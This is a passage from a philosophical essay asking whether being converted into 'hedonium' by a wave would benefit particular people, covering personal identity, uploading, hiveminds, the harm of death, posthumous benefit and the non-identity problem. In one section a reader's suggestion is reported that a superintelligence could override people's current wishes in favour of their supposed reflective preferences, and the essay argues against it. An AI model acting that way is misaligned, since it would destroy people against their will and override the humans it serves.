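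Olson's explanation is that a thing has to cause its own continued existence. Other things can help, as food and doctors do, but they can't be the whole cause. The man who steps out of the transporter exists because of the machine, which could have made him even if the Captain had never lived. Olson admits that he has no complete answer here, and this is probably the weakest point in his case. The machine could have made such a man by luck, but in fact it copied the Captain, and the man has the Captain's memories because the Captain had them first. Parfit allows that an unusual but reliable cause might be enough. For Olson the causal route has to stay inside the organism, and much of the disagreement is over whether it matters that the route passes through a recording.

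Animalists also have a problem with brain transplants. If surgeons moved Anna's cerebrum into another body and kept her old body breathing, most people would expect her to wake up in the new one. An animalist would probably have to say that Anna stays in the old body, with no thoughts, and that the person who wakes up worrying about Anna's daughter is someone else.

Zimmerman tries to show how a believer in resurrection could satisfy the causal requirement without any stolen corpses. In his "falling elevator" model, the dying body is miraculously able to jump to safety at the last moment, like a cartoon character who leaps out of a plunging elevator just before it hits the basement. The model indicates that, to satisfy someone like van Inwagen, a conversion machine would have to get Anna's body to carry on its own life somewhere else, which a scanner doesn't do.

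### Four ways to convert Anna

Parfit and Olson would agree that Anna does not survive a process that reuses her atoms and keeps no record of her. This is also the most likely reading of what happens to Emma. Parfit describes a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his body with cells less and less like the originals. At the far end, they destroy all of him and make a replica of Greta Garbo, which he says would clearly not be him. Hedonium would be even less like Anna than the replica is like Parfit, since the replica would at least seem to remember a childhood. Anna's organism is gone too, so she gets 0, and the 1,000 belongs to someone else, if it belongs to anyone.

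Parfit's and Olson's views disagree about scanning and uploading. Suppose a machine destroys Anna's brain while recording it, then runs the recording as software. If the software is conscious and has her memories, plans and character, Parfit's view implies that this is about as good for her as surviving. Olson would say that she is dead and that her replacement isn't even an organism. The philosopher David Chalmers takes both sides seriously. He sees a strong reason to doubt that Anna would survive as the upload, because if the original survived the scan, the upload would seem to be someone else.

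Even if Parfit is right, a scan does nothing for Anna until someone runs it. An uploaded Anna is also not yet hedonium, because she still wants to see Beth and still has bad days. Running her would take resources, so a pure maximiser of pleasure, like Bostrom's superintelligence, would probably try to avoid it.

The new minds might instead rebuild her much later from whatever traces she left, as some of the minds in "True Names" do with their predecessors. Parfit thinks the delay alone makes no difference, because if a signal can take three minutes to reach Mars, it can take a million years. Olson thinks nothing that decay or fire has totally destroyed can exist again, although he allows for debate about someone whose remains are still largely intact.

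Unlike a complete scan, letters, photographs and other people's memories record only a small part of anyone's life, so the builders would have to invent the rest. Suppose they guess that Anna once fell off a red bicycle, and she did. The rebuilt woman's "memory" of the fall is accurate, but Anna's fall had no part in causing it. Even a follower of Parfit who accepts almost any cause of continuity would find no cause here. The rebuilt Anna would be connected to the original only where the traces were good. Parfit could say that this preserves some of what matters, but how much would depend on the records, and little more than a name might be preserved of a woman who left no letters.

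Gradual alteration reverses the two verdicts. Suppose treatment slowly turns Anna into a mind that only feels bliss, without killing her. Suppose also, for illustration, that each month she keeps nine tenths of the memories, plans and traits she had the month before. Neighbouring months stay closely linked throughout, but only about 8 per cent of the original Anna is left after two years, and about 0.2 per cent after five. Parfit counts the direct links as well as the chain, so on his view Anna at the start has little reason to look forward to the greatest bliss, which arrives when almost nothing directly connects her with whoever feels it.

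For an animalist, Anna is still alive on the last day if the same organism is alive, and the bliss is hers. Whether it is good for her depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say it is, while an objective list theorist would object that she no longer knows anything or loves anyone.

So Anna could reasonably want to know which view is true before choosing between a scanner and five years of treatment. Parfit would recommend the scanner. On Olson's view, only the treatment would keep her alive, and even that would fail if it also replaced her body with hardware, because at some point there would be no organism left.

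The pace of a change doesn't seem to determine whether the person survives it. Ordinary growth turns an infant into an adult who remembers nothing of infancy, and nobody regards that as a death. But growth adds abilities and memories, while this treatment removes them until only pleasure remains. Advanced dementia without the fear and confusion is a closer comparison. Chalmers suggests a kinder gradual process, in which each replacement part does the same work as the piece of brain it replaces. He thinks this would be the safest way to upload, because it is hard to find a moment at which the person dies. But this process would keep Anna's mind as it is, so it would not turn her into something that only feels bliss.

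### Joining a larger mind

One of Ozy's readers hoped that the wave might combine everyone into a single enormous experience. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, argues that roughly this kind of merging could be desirable. It asks readers to imagine that something like the Borg, the collective of absorbed individuals in *Star Trek*, arrives on Earth tomorrow but lets each person choose whether to join.

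They distinguish two ways people can merge. With rational unity, a group shares beliefs, aims and plans closely enough to count as a single agent, as a couple or a well-run company sometimes does. With phenomenological unity, its members share experiences, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. Both come in degrees. In a hivemind "in the broad sense", individuals form an additional agent that matters morally. In a hivemind in the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective and nobody could recover them as separate beings.

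Their first argument for merging is that people want intimacy, and sharing experience would remove the barrier between minds that limits it. A unified group could also solve problems that no individual can, and it might act more impartially, since its members would no longer favour themselves. Finally, merging might make life more meaningful by connecting people to something larger, and let them take part in a life that continues long after their bodies would have died.

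The last of these promises is hard to reconcile with what Danaher and Petersen say about consent. They insist that nobody should be forced to join, and they consider whether anyone could validly agree to an irreversible merger. If joining means dissolving one's individuality, they think the closest comparison may be with voluntary euthanasia or suicide, which also end in the death of the self. In that case Anna can't also count the collective's long life as an extension of her own. They add that, unlike in those cases, some components of the person, including aspects of her sentience, would carry on inside the larger mind. That may be better than nothing, but Olson observes that the survival of one of your carbon atoms inside another living person would not let you live again, and the survival of a small part of Anna's sentience might do only slightly more for her.

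Broad hiveminds are much better for Anna. If she can still remember her own life, pursue some of her own aims and leave when she wants to, she has probably survived on Parfit's view, and on Olson's too if her body is still alive. Danaher and Petersen sensibly recommend that people try moderate merging before doing anything permanent.

Hedonium would be a poor example of the society they defend, because most of their argument is about intimacy, achievement and moral behaviour, and a mind that consists only of pleasure has none of these. People also have no choice about the wave.

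### If there is no deep self to lose

Danaher and Petersen also draw on the idea that Anna may never have had the kind of self that people fear losing, which would make the search for her look misguided. Some of the Buddhist texts that Parfit quotes come close to this idea. One says that the person is only a conventional name for a set of elements. Another says that there is no person to be found, "Just suffering piled up like grass and sticks."

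Parfit doesn't go quite so far. He thinks persons exist in the way nations do, even though a nation is nothing over and above people living together on some territory. He contrasts this with witches, who never existed; there were only persecuted women. Still, he found his view liberating. Danaher and Petersen quote him as saying that he had felt imprisoned in himself, and that when he changed his view "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". Buddhists in the Abhidharma tradition likewise hold that attachment to the self causes greed, pride and much of our suffering.

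Someone could use these ideas to defend conversion. If Anna is just a series of connected experiences, destroying her only means that one series stops and a far more pleasant one begins.

But conversion without a record destroys the series as well as the supposed self. Parfit's view comforts people about teletransportation because their memories, intentions and character carry on. None of these survive when the wave takes Anna apart for material, and that is the loss that Parfit thinks matters. Anna also wants to live so that she can bring up her daughter, not because she believes she has an indivisible soul. The wave prevents her from doing that, whatever the truth about selves.

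Danaher and Petersen also consider a practical objection from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A human body has many competing motives but can only do one thing at a time, so whoever lives in it has to settle on a plan and act as a single agent. This unity comes from the need to act, and no discovery about souls would remove it. Danaher and Petersen reply that the need depends on present technology, and that some people seem not to feel it very strongly, such as Galen Strawson, who experiences his life as a succession of short-lived selves. If Anna were like Strawson, losing the next forty years might deprive her present self of less, because later selves would have had most of those years.

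But this argument could only make her loss smaller. A benefit needs someone to receive it, and the argument makes it harder to find anyone who lasts long enough to do so. If nothing deep connects Anna today with Anna in ten years, then nothing deep connects her with the new mind either, and in the case without records there is no shallow connection. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the 50 units were never Anna's to lose and that the 1,000 are not hers to gain. We could then only compare amounts of good experience that belong to no one. That comparison may be a reason to call the converted world impersonally better, but it gives Anna no reason to think that conversion would be good for *her*.

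### If there is only one subject

Daniel Kolak and Arnold Zuboff defend a stranger view, which Kolak named open individualism. They hold that there is only one subject of experience and that every experience belongs to it. On this view, Anna and the new mind are the same subject, just as Anna on Monday and Anna on Tuesday are.

If they are right, the table of Anna, Beth and the new mind should have only one row, for a single subject who gets 130 without conversion and 1,000 with it. Conversion would benefit everybody, including the people it destroys, and total utilitarianism would be a kind of self-interest. Even Beth would not miss out, because the same subject who would have lived her life gets the bliss instead.

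One person can have experiences that are cut off from each other, as Parfit's discussion of divided minds illustrates. This offers a reply to the seemingly obvious objection that Anna won't feel the new mind's pleasure. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the fibres that connect the two halves of a patient's brain. In a simplified version of the tests that followed, the patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked for the only colour he can see, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit imagines dividing his own mind like this during a physics exam to try two calculations at once, then reuniting it after ten minutes. Neither half is aware of the other's thoughts in the meantime, yet it is hard to believe that more than one person sat the exam. An open individualist can say that people in general are like these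 two halves, except that they never reunite.

Zuboff also argues that an experience is mine only because of the immediate way it is present to whoever has it. Every experience is present in this way, so he concludes that all experiences are equally mine. He adds that on ordinary views my existence is extraordinarily lucky, since a different sperm would have produced someone else. On his view, I was bound to exist as long as anyone did.

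The mistake is to infer that every experience belongs to one owner because every experience seems to be "mine". Every place is "here" to the people in it, but that doesn't mean there is only one place. When Anna and Beth each say "this pain is mine", both can be right because they are talking about different people. The argument from luck has a similar flaw. Someone who wins a lottery against enormous odds shouldn't conclude that every ticket holder has won.

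Parfit's exam case also proves less than an open individualist needs. Parfit counts one person there because both halves remember the same past and are working on the same exam question, and ten minutes later one mind remembers both calculations. Nothing like that connects Anna with a mind built out of her after her death.

If open individualism is true, though, conversion would be good for Anna in the same sense that a burglar's enjoyment of her stolen television is good for her. The burglar's pleasure would also be hers, and if it outweighed her annoyance at losing the television, she would be better off overall. Few people who ask whether the wave will be good for them would find this reassuring.

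## A dead person whose wish comes true: whether events after death can be good for someone

Suppose the wave keeps no record of Anna, so she simply dies. In the table, she then loses 50 units. This assumes that an early death can be bad for the person who dies, which the Greek philosopher Epicurus denied around 300 BC. If he was right, conversion takes nothing from Anna that she has reason to mind losing. But conversion would be *good* for her only if something that happened after her death benefited her.

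### Epicurus and the 50 units

Epicurus was a hedonist about well-being, and he pointed out that nobody exists when they are dead, since "when death is present, then we are not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the steps from these remarks to his conclusion that death is nothing to us. If hedonism is true, only a painful experience can be bad for a person in itself. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself. Something can also be bad because of what it leads to, but Epicurus seems to have counted only the experiences it makes a person *have*, such as later pain. Being dead doesn't make a person have any, so it isn't bad in that way either.

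Epicurus's argument does not rule out harm from dying in pain or from dreading death beforehand. If the wave is painless, then on his view the only harm it does to Emma's family is the distress they feel before it arrives.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that death is bad because of what it takes away, a possibility Epicurus had overlooked. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain, and would be bad for her if it made her sleep through a party she would have enjoyed. Even a hedonist can accept this, since someone who misses a pleasure has less pleasure overall, whether or not missing it is unpleasant.

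This view, called the deprivation account, compares whole lives. If Anna's life so far has contained 70 units, it will total 70 if the wave kills her and 120 if she lives. Her death is therefore bad for her by 50 units, whatever her past was like. The account also implies that being killed by the wave would be good for a person whose remaining years would have held more bad than good. Nagel resisted this because he thought that experience has positive value in itself, whatever its content, so life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who would rather be unconscious than feel the surgeon's knife already thinks that some experience is worse than none.

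Among philosophers who think death can harm the person who dies, most now explain the harm as deprivation, according to *Death's Distinctive Harm*. But missing out on something good isn't always a harm. If a stranger means to give Anna a winning lottery ticket and has a fatal stroke on the way, Anna's life goes worse than it would have, but it would be odd to say the stroke harmed her. Nagel agreed that some possibilities must be too remote for their loss to be a misfortune.

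Someone might object that nobody in Emma's world could stop the wave, so another forty years were never really available. Nagel replied that if everybody were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less bad for being inevitable, and he saw no reason to treat a deprivation differently. In any case, Anna's next forty years are the ordinary continuation of a life she already has, which is not much like a lottery prize.

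Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody is upset about not having existed before they were born, so nobody should be upset about not existing after they die. Nagel replied that death deprives Anna of time she would otherwise have had, but not being born earlier doesn't, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. He admitted in a footnote that this seemed too sophisticated to explain how people feel. A simpler explanation is that Anna has plans that she can only carry out in the future.

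### When death is bad for her

If the wave kills Anna on a Tuesday, it is hard to say *when* she is worse off because of it. Julian Lamont says Tuesday, because that is when the event ensures she will lose the goods. But someone who catches flu on Tuesday and feels ill on Friday is worse off on Friday. Neil Feit and Ben Bradley would therefore say that Anna is worse off from Wednesday onwards, during the years she would have enjoyed.

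This fits the flu, but it requires Anna to have some level of well-being on Wednesday, presumably zero, for comparison with the level she would have had. A bag of concrete doesn't have a well-being of zero. It isn't the kind of thing that can do well or badly, and by Wednesday there may be even less of Anna than there is of the concrete. (The 0 in Anna's row of the table is safe from this objection, because it only says how much more good her life will contain.)

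George Pitcher suggested that death can make someone worse off *before* it happens. If Anna wants in March to see her daughter grow up, and the wave will kill Anna in June, then in March she already has a desire that will go unfulfilled.

Nagel thought that a person has a definite place in time but that her misfortunes need not. Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, he observed, but when was he taller? Fred Feldman similarly treats the badness of a death as a timeless fact about how two totals compare. This seems the best answer for Anna. Her life contains 70 units when it could have contained 120, and 70 does not become less than 120 on any particular day. Many bad things, such as headaches, do happen at a particular time, but that doesn't mean they all must.

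### What the fulfilled wish adds

Suppose instead that Anna wants above all for the universe to be full of bliss. The wave kills her, and afterwards the universe fills with bliss.

A hedonist would say that this adds nothing to her life, since she feels none of it. She may have died happy because she knew what was coming, but a convincing hoax would have made her just as happy. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) mentions one exception, Feldman's version of hedonism, in which pleasure taken in something true is worth more. On that version, Anna's last cheerful afternoon was worth more if the wave really was hedonium than if it was grey goo. If Anna was a strict hedonist of the ordinary kind, she would have had to accept that getting her dearest wish would do her no good.

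Desire theory makes it much easier to say that the bliss was good for her. She wanted it to come about, and it did. On standard versions, a desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person ever finds out.

For an objective list theorist, it matters what Anna did. Dorothy Grover has argued that events after a person's death can change the value of what she accomplished. If Anna spent thirty years designing the probes that carry the wave, their success might complete her life's great achievement, and their failure might mean she had wasted those years. If she only hoped that somebody would build them, there is no achievement to complete. Some lists also count knowledge as good and false belief as bad. If Anna died expecting bliss and the bliss came, she would avoid one false belief, which is a very small benefit.

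### How a dead woman could gain

Pitcher's paper "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) is the standard defence of the idea that events can harm people who have already died. Pitcher admitted that the dead "are so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*), which makes it hard to see how they could be wronged. His solution, which Hauskeller (2017) also describes, was that the victim is the person as she was when alive, whom he calls the "ante-mortem" person. Roughly, an event is a misfortune for someone if it goes against one of her important desires or interests, and people have many desires about what happens after they die. Heathwood assumes that posthumous benefit and harm are either both possible or both impossible, so if Pitcher is right, it can also be good for a woman if her wish comes true after her death.

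One argument for this view starts from harms that people never feel. Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while being polite to his face. Many people think this is bad for him even if he never suspects it. Joel Feinberg thought that a secret libel would injure him, because he wanted a good reputation for its own sake and not only to avoid embarrassment. If events we never learn about can harm us while we are alive, events after our death may be able to harm us too.

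This argument has a gap, because the man with false friends at least exists while they laugh at him. In the 1970s Feinberg tried to close it by saying that the true victims are a person's *interests*, which can outlast her. He gave this up in 1984 because it seemed to make each interest "a little person in its own right", and adopted a view like Pitcher's. A few philosophers still hold that the harm or benefit occurs after death. In *Value After Death*, Frugé argues that a person can have well-being even then.

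Critics object that Pitcher's view requires the future to change the past. Ernest Partridge wrote that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life." Heathwood answers with the example of Mia, who lights a cigarette and says it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. The new cigarette doesn't change the old one, but it makes it true that the old one was not her last. In the same way, the wave doesn't change Anna's last morning, but it makes it true that the wish she had that morning would come true. Her life seems to change after her death only because other people learn something that was true all along.

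That answers the objection about backward causation, but a critic can still reasonably ask why a fact of this kind should make Anna better off. David Velleman thinks that how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present, not about her relation to her future. Nagel's best counterexample is an intelligent man who is left in the condition of a contented infant by a brain injury. He feels fine, but something terrible has happened to him, which we can see only by looking at who he was and what he might have become. So at least some misfortunes are not facts about a person's present state. It is harder to believe that Anna was better off at breakfast ten years ago because of something that happens long after her death, but Pitcher's view implies this if she had the wish then.

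A different problem comes from desires that people no longer have. Richard Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when the son turns fifty. If the son hates the idea by then, nobody would think he should ride it just because he wanted to at six. Anna, too, no longer wants anything once she is dead, so perhaps her old wishes don't count either.

Parfit noted that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want the thing only if we still want it when the time comes. Anna's wish for the universe is not conditional in this way. Heathwood doubts that this is enough to explain why her wish counts, since the boy might have insisted that he wanted the ride *whatever* he came to think later, and it still seems harmless to ignore him. One could add that the boy changed his mind and Anna did not. But if he had lost the desire by hitting his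 head, we would still ignore it. Nobody seems to have a fully satisfying account of why the wishes of the dead count when desires that the living have lost don't, and this is a more serious problem for Pitcher than backward causation.

### Parfit's stranger

Even if a desire can benefit someone by coming true after her death, not every desire does. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

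He suggests that desire theorists should count only desires about a person's own life. A person's wish for a particular kind of funeral would count, since the funeral is their own. Anna's wish for a blissful universe would not, because it is about the universe, and she would have wanted the same for a universe she had never lived in. At first sight, her case is like the stranger's recovery. The outcome she wanted is enormously larger, but its size doesn't make it any more a part of her life.

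The designer of the probes has a better claim. Heathwood considers counting only *aims*, which a person does something to bring about, and the success of the wave would then be a success for her. But he is rather generous about what makes something an aim, since he thinks it is enough for a man who wants cremation to make his wish known. If it were, Parfit could have made the stranger's cure a benefit to himself by telling a friend that he hoped for it. An aim presumably has to take up more of someone's life than that.

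Some desire theorists propose a much stricter test. Mark Overvold counts only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time. The universe can fill with bliss without Anna, so on his theory this outcome doesn't benefit even the designer of the probes.

### When the wish could be worth more than 50

Suppose for the sake of argument that Anna's wish does count. It still has to make up for the 50 units she loses.

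How hard this is depends partly on whether a thwarted wish is bad or merely fails to be good. If fulfilment is worth 30 and failure nothing, Anna's life totals 70 + 50 = 120 without the wave and 70 + 30 = 100 with it, so the wave is worse for her by 20. If failure is worth −30, her life totals 70 + 50 − 30 = 90 without the wave and 100 with it, so the wave is better for her by 10. A desire theorist who accepts the second sum has to hold that this one wish outweighs everything else Anna would get by living, including things she doesn't want yet but would come to want, since the 50 covers all of that.

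Both sums also assume that the wish comes true only if Anna dies. But if the wave left humans a preserve, as Bostrom suggested, Anna would get almost everything she wished for and keep her 50 units. Her wish would require her death only if she wanted *everything* to become bliss, with no exception for her. A few people may want that, though it is a strange thing to want above all else.

The benefit could be enormous if each year of bliss fulfils Anna's wish again. If each fulfilment is worth a thousandth of a unit, her gains equal her losses after 50,000 years, and the bliss might last for billions. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, thinks that sums like this discredit the whole idea that events after death can be good or bad for someone. He describes Rosa, who has a superb life and dies at a hundred with one mild wish outstanding, that people speak well of her. Her neighbours decide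 she was the Antichrist and found a cult that reviles her every day for thousands of years. If each insult harms her slightly, the insults eventually outweigh her hundred good years, and her life was not worth living. If someone had warned her of this when she was thirty, she would have had good reason to kill herself before she formed any such wish, or at least before she did anything the cult could revile. Kultgen finds this absurd and concludes that events after death can't harm anyone.

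Conversely, Anna's 50,000 years would give her a self-interested reason to throw away a happy life so that the bliss could start. This seems no more sensible than Rosa's suicide.

Kultgen considers the reply that harm after death could never outweigh the good in a life, and answers that such harm would then be too trivial to care about. If the reply were right, no wish fulfilled after death could make up for Anna's 50 units. He also rejects the reply that a wish can fail only once. A partner's secret affair lasting years surely harms someone more than a single secret kiss would, even if the wish for fidelity is the same in both cases.

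But we can avoid the absurd sum in Anna's case without deciding what to say about Rosa. People may be able to insult Rosa any number of times, but Anna's wish is for the universe to be full of bliss, and once it is full, her wish can't be fulfilled any further. The benefit to her then depends on how much she wanted it.

David Boonin proposes measuring this by a person's preferences. If she would take as much trouble to avoid an unfelt harm as a felt one, the two are equally bad for her. On this measure, if Anna would sincerely give up the rest of her life for a blissful universe, its arrival is worth more than 50 to her.

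But people also prefer things for the sake of others. A father who runs into a burning house to save his son may prefer the outcome in which he dies and the boy lives. We call this a sacrifice because he loses by it. If getting what he most wanted made up for dying, he would have gained overall, and we could admire him only for his good judgement. Anna may well be like him. She could be right to want the bliss more than her own life and still lose by dying for it.

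For the wave to leave Anna better off, the bliss must be her own project, not merely something she approves of. It must matter to her, *for her own sake*, more than everything else she could have had, and it must be impossible to achieve while she is alive. Someone with an unusual life could meet all these conditions, but most people who like the idea of hedonium fall far short of them.

### Someone who wanted to go on living

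Jonas also has 50 units ahead of him. He has no views about the universe. Above all, he wants to go on living and see his sons grow up, and the wave that fulfils Anna's wish prevents this.

The philosopher Bernard Williams would call a father's desire to give his child a good start a categorical desire, because it gives him a reason to stay alive. Other desires, such as wanting to be warm this winter, apply only if we are still alive. Williams thought that categorical desires give life meaning, and that a premature death is a misfortune because it thwarts them. On a desire theory, Jonas therefore loses the 50 units, and he may lose more if a thwarted wish is bad in itself.

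Jonas's losses could continue after his death. Pitcher gives the example of a parent who wants his child to have a happy upbringing even if he isn't there to provide it. If the child falls gravely ill after the parent dies, Pitcher thinks the parent is worse off, because it was true while he was alive that this wish would fail. On this view, if the wave reached Jonas a week before it reached his sons, it would harm him twice. Anyone who uses Pitcher's view to argue that Anna benefits has to accept that Jonas suffers this second harm, and it is safe to assume there are more people like him.

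With ten days' warning, Jonas might try to protect himself by giving up every desire that the wave would thwart. For example, he could make his desire to see his sons grow up conditional on his survival. Steven Luper argues that this backfires. Death also prevents people from forming and fulfilling new desires, so Jonas would still miss out on those, and he would have spent his last ten days trying not to care about his children.

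### What people would want if they reflected

One of Ozy's readers replied in defence of the wave, imagining a superintelligence that could predict, with great confidence, that people who reflected under ideal conditions would conclude they should have become hedonium sooner. Perhaps, the reader suggested, it should then override what they want now in favour of what they would want on reflection. The reader was making a claim about morality. If it is also a claim about what would be good for Jonas, it implies that he benefits when the wave fulfils a desire he has never had.

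It is usually sensible to ask what someone would want if he knew more. If Jonas refuses a medicine because he wrongly thinks it is poison, we can say that he would want it if he knew the facts, and that it would be good for him. What he would want helps us identify the benefit, but the benefit itself is his recovery. The wave kills him, so it brings him nothing like a recovery. Any benefit to him would have to consist entirely in the fulfilment of a desire he would have had if he had known more.

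Pitcher's view can't account for this gain, because it places the benefit at the times when a person had the desire, and Jonas never had it. He wanted the opposite while he was alive, so on Pitcher's view the wave harmed him. One could instead say that the benefit has no date, but it would still be hard to explain why it belongs to Jonas and not to the wiser, imaginary man who wanted the wave.

The best-known link between idealised desires and well-being comes from Peter Railton. He thinks that something can be good for a person only if he would find it at least somewhat attractive "if he were rational and aware". Otherwise we would have an "intolerably alienated" idea of his good. This test can rule things out, but passing it doesn't show that something is good for him. If Jonas would still find conversion repellent after reflecting, Railton's test implies that it is not good for him. If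 he would come to find it attractive, conversion passes the test, but we still need to explain how it benefits him. Parfit would probably find the stranger's recovery attractive however long he reflected, but it would not benefit Parfit.

The reflective Jonas's reason for choosing conversion also matters. He might come to believe that enormous quantities of bliss are worth more than one man and his sons, but that would be a conclusion about what is impersonally good. His choice would show that conversion was good for him only if he made it because he had concluded that he was better off dead. It is not obvious what a healthy man with 50 good units ahead of him could learn that would support that conclusion.

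Reflection might also change Jonas a great deal. Williams doubted that he would want a future life he could reach only by replacing the desires that made up his character. If ten thousand years of thinking turned Jonas into somebody who no longer cared about his sons, that person's approval would be rather weak evidence of what is good for the Jonas who cares about them.

The reader who assumed a kinder wave, one that reassembles people, compared it to a parent who makes a child go along with something for her own good and accepts her anger in the meantime. Parents do this with vaccinations, and they are often right, because the child is healthier for it and may one day agree that it was worth it. Emma could grow up and agree too if she survived being reassembled. But the comparison fails if the wave only uses her for material, because there will be no older Emma to be healthier or agree.

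## The daughter who is never born: whether non-existence can be better or worse for anyone

Beth never exists, so unlike Anna and Jonas, she has no wishes for the wave to fulfil or thwart. Conversion could be good or bad for her only if never existing can be better or worse for her than the life she would have had, which has a value of 80 in the table. Many philosophers think this comparison is impossible.

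### Choices that decide who exists

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start that affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and she would have given that child a better start. Most people think she should wait. Waiting would not be better for the boy she has now, however, because he would never have lived. This undercuts the obvious reason to give her, which is that waiting would be better for her child. Suppose the boy's life contains 40 units and the later child's would contain 70. The boy can't complain that he got 40 instead of 70, because he could never have had 70.

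Parfit's other main example is a community that must decide whether to conserve its resources or use them up. Depletion would make life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse after that, though still worth living. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the two futures would have no people in common. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. The people born into the depleted world can't say that depletion made them worse off, because they would never have existed without it.

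Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Both choices seem wrong because of what they do to later people, yet neither is worse for any of those people.

Conversion also decides who exists. The new mind has nothing to complain about, and Beth is in the position of the child the girl would have had if she had waited. The wave could prevent Beth's birth even if it narrowly missed the Earth, because ten days of panic would change when people conceived, and almost the entire next generation would be different people. Hardly anyone would think the near miss was a disaster for the billions who would now never be born. This is some evidence that we don't ordinarily think of never existing as a loss to anyone, though it may just be that nobody knows whom to feel sorry for.

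### Whether the new mind could be Beth

Conversion would be wonderful for Beth if the new mind were Beth. The wave might even make that mind out of the atoms she would have had.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argued that a person's origin is essential to her. *On the Non-Necessity of Origin* (2020), a critical discussion, explains the claim as meaning that a human being must have come from the parents whose sperm and egg she actually grew from. Kripke doubted that the Queen of England could have been born to different parents. Another couple's daughter could have looked like her and lived in her palaces, but would have been someone else.

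If Kripke is right, the new mind is not Beth, because it doesn't grow from Anna's egg. Making it from that egg's atoms would not make it Beth either, since a machine that breaks an egg down into carbon and hydrogen is not using it as an egg.

Kripke made a similar claim about inanimate objects. He thought that a table, for example, could not have been made from different wood. It doesn't follow that whatever a carpenter makes from that wood is the same table, or a table at all. Similarly, identical twins grow from one egg and one sperm, but they are two people. So even if the new mind is more like a table than a child, the fact that it is made from Beth's matter doesn't show that it is Beth.

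It is also unclear which atoms would have been Beth's. People constantly replace their atoms, and some of those in Beth at forty might have been in one of Jonas's sons ten years earlier. If having a person's atoms were enough to be that person, a mind made from those atoms could be both Beth and the son.

If Kripke is wrong, Beth could perhaps have had a different beginning, but something would still have to make this mind hers. Anna might leave a recording of her memories and character for a machine to run, but Beth has none to record, so psychological continuity can't connect her to anything.

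The wave could instead keep the right egg and sperm, let them grow into a child, and then fill her life with bliss, though this would be a very indirect way to make hedonium. That child would probably be Beth, and she would have 1,000 units instead of 80.

### The argument against comparing

Comparativists think that we can compare Beth's life with her never existing, so they can call conversion worse for her if that life would have been good. McMahan's argument against them is the standard one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break it into premises, for which the philosopher Krister Bykvist has supplied names. In Beth's case, they are:

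- *Converse*: if living is better for Beth than never existing, then never existing is worse for her than living.
- *Accessibility*: if never existing is worse for her, then it would still be worse for her if it came about.
- *Actualism*: nothing is better or worse for a person who never exists.

If living is better for Beth, the first two premises imply that never existing would be worse for her if the wave came. Actualism rules this out, so living can't be better for her. As John Broome put it, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". By the same reasoning, never existing can't be better for Beth even if her life would have been terrible, because it would have to be better for her in a world that doesn't contain her.

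Parfit, Broome and Bykvist all accept this argument. Parfit and Bykvist, like McMahan, think a life of 80 can still be good for Beth in the absolute sense. Broome would rather not use the phrase "a life worth living" to compare a life with nothing. He thinks it should be "a life worth continuing", which compares a longer life with a shorter one. *Better than Nothing* also calls it puzzling to say that a good life is "better than nothing", since it is hard to see what "nothing" could refer to. It favours an analysis based on how a life is structured over time.

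It is hard to deny Converse, because "worse" just means the reverse of "better". Comparativists therefore have to reject Accessibility or Actualism.

### Zero for someone who isn't there

Melinda Roberts rejects Actualism. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote her example of Nora, whose life is not worth living. If Nora had never existed, she would have had no properties, and Roberts reasons that an empty set of properties adds up to zero well-being. Nora's actual well-being is below zero, so Roberts concludes that it would have been better for her never to exist. Similarly, Matthew Adler tentatively proposes giving a possible person a utility of zero in any outcome where she does not exist.

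This lets us write 0 where the table has "never exists". Beth then loses 80 units from conversion if her life would have been worth 80, and gains 20 if it would have been worth −20. The new mind gains 1,000.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that Roberts seems to contradict herself, because having zero well-being is a property and Nora is supposed to have no properties. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, compare zero well-being with zero temperature. A lake at zero degrees has a temperature, so we can call it warmer than a freezer at −20. The number seven has no temperature, so nobody would call it warmer than the freezer. Never existing seems more like having no temperature than like being at zero.

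Bykvist has also pointed out that if we treated every never-born person like an existing person whose well-being is zero, we would have to recognise a vast inequality that nobody has noticed, since for each moderately happy person there would be countless others at zero. Someone who took this inequality seriously could not treat the empty cells in the table as just a bookkeeping device.

### A comparison that needs Beth to exist

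Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think comparativists can do without the zero. They accept that nothing would be worse for Beth if she never existed, but deny Accessibility.

The argument starts from the fact that "better for" relates three things: two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so the state in which Beth never exists can be compared with others even if it never comes about. Beth, however, is a concrete person. If there is no conversion and she is enjoying her life at thirty, all three things exist, and she can truthfully say that living is better for her than never existing. If the conversion happens, Beth never exists and the relation can't hold. So if Beth is alive, never existing is worse for her than living, but it would not have been worse for her if she had never existed.

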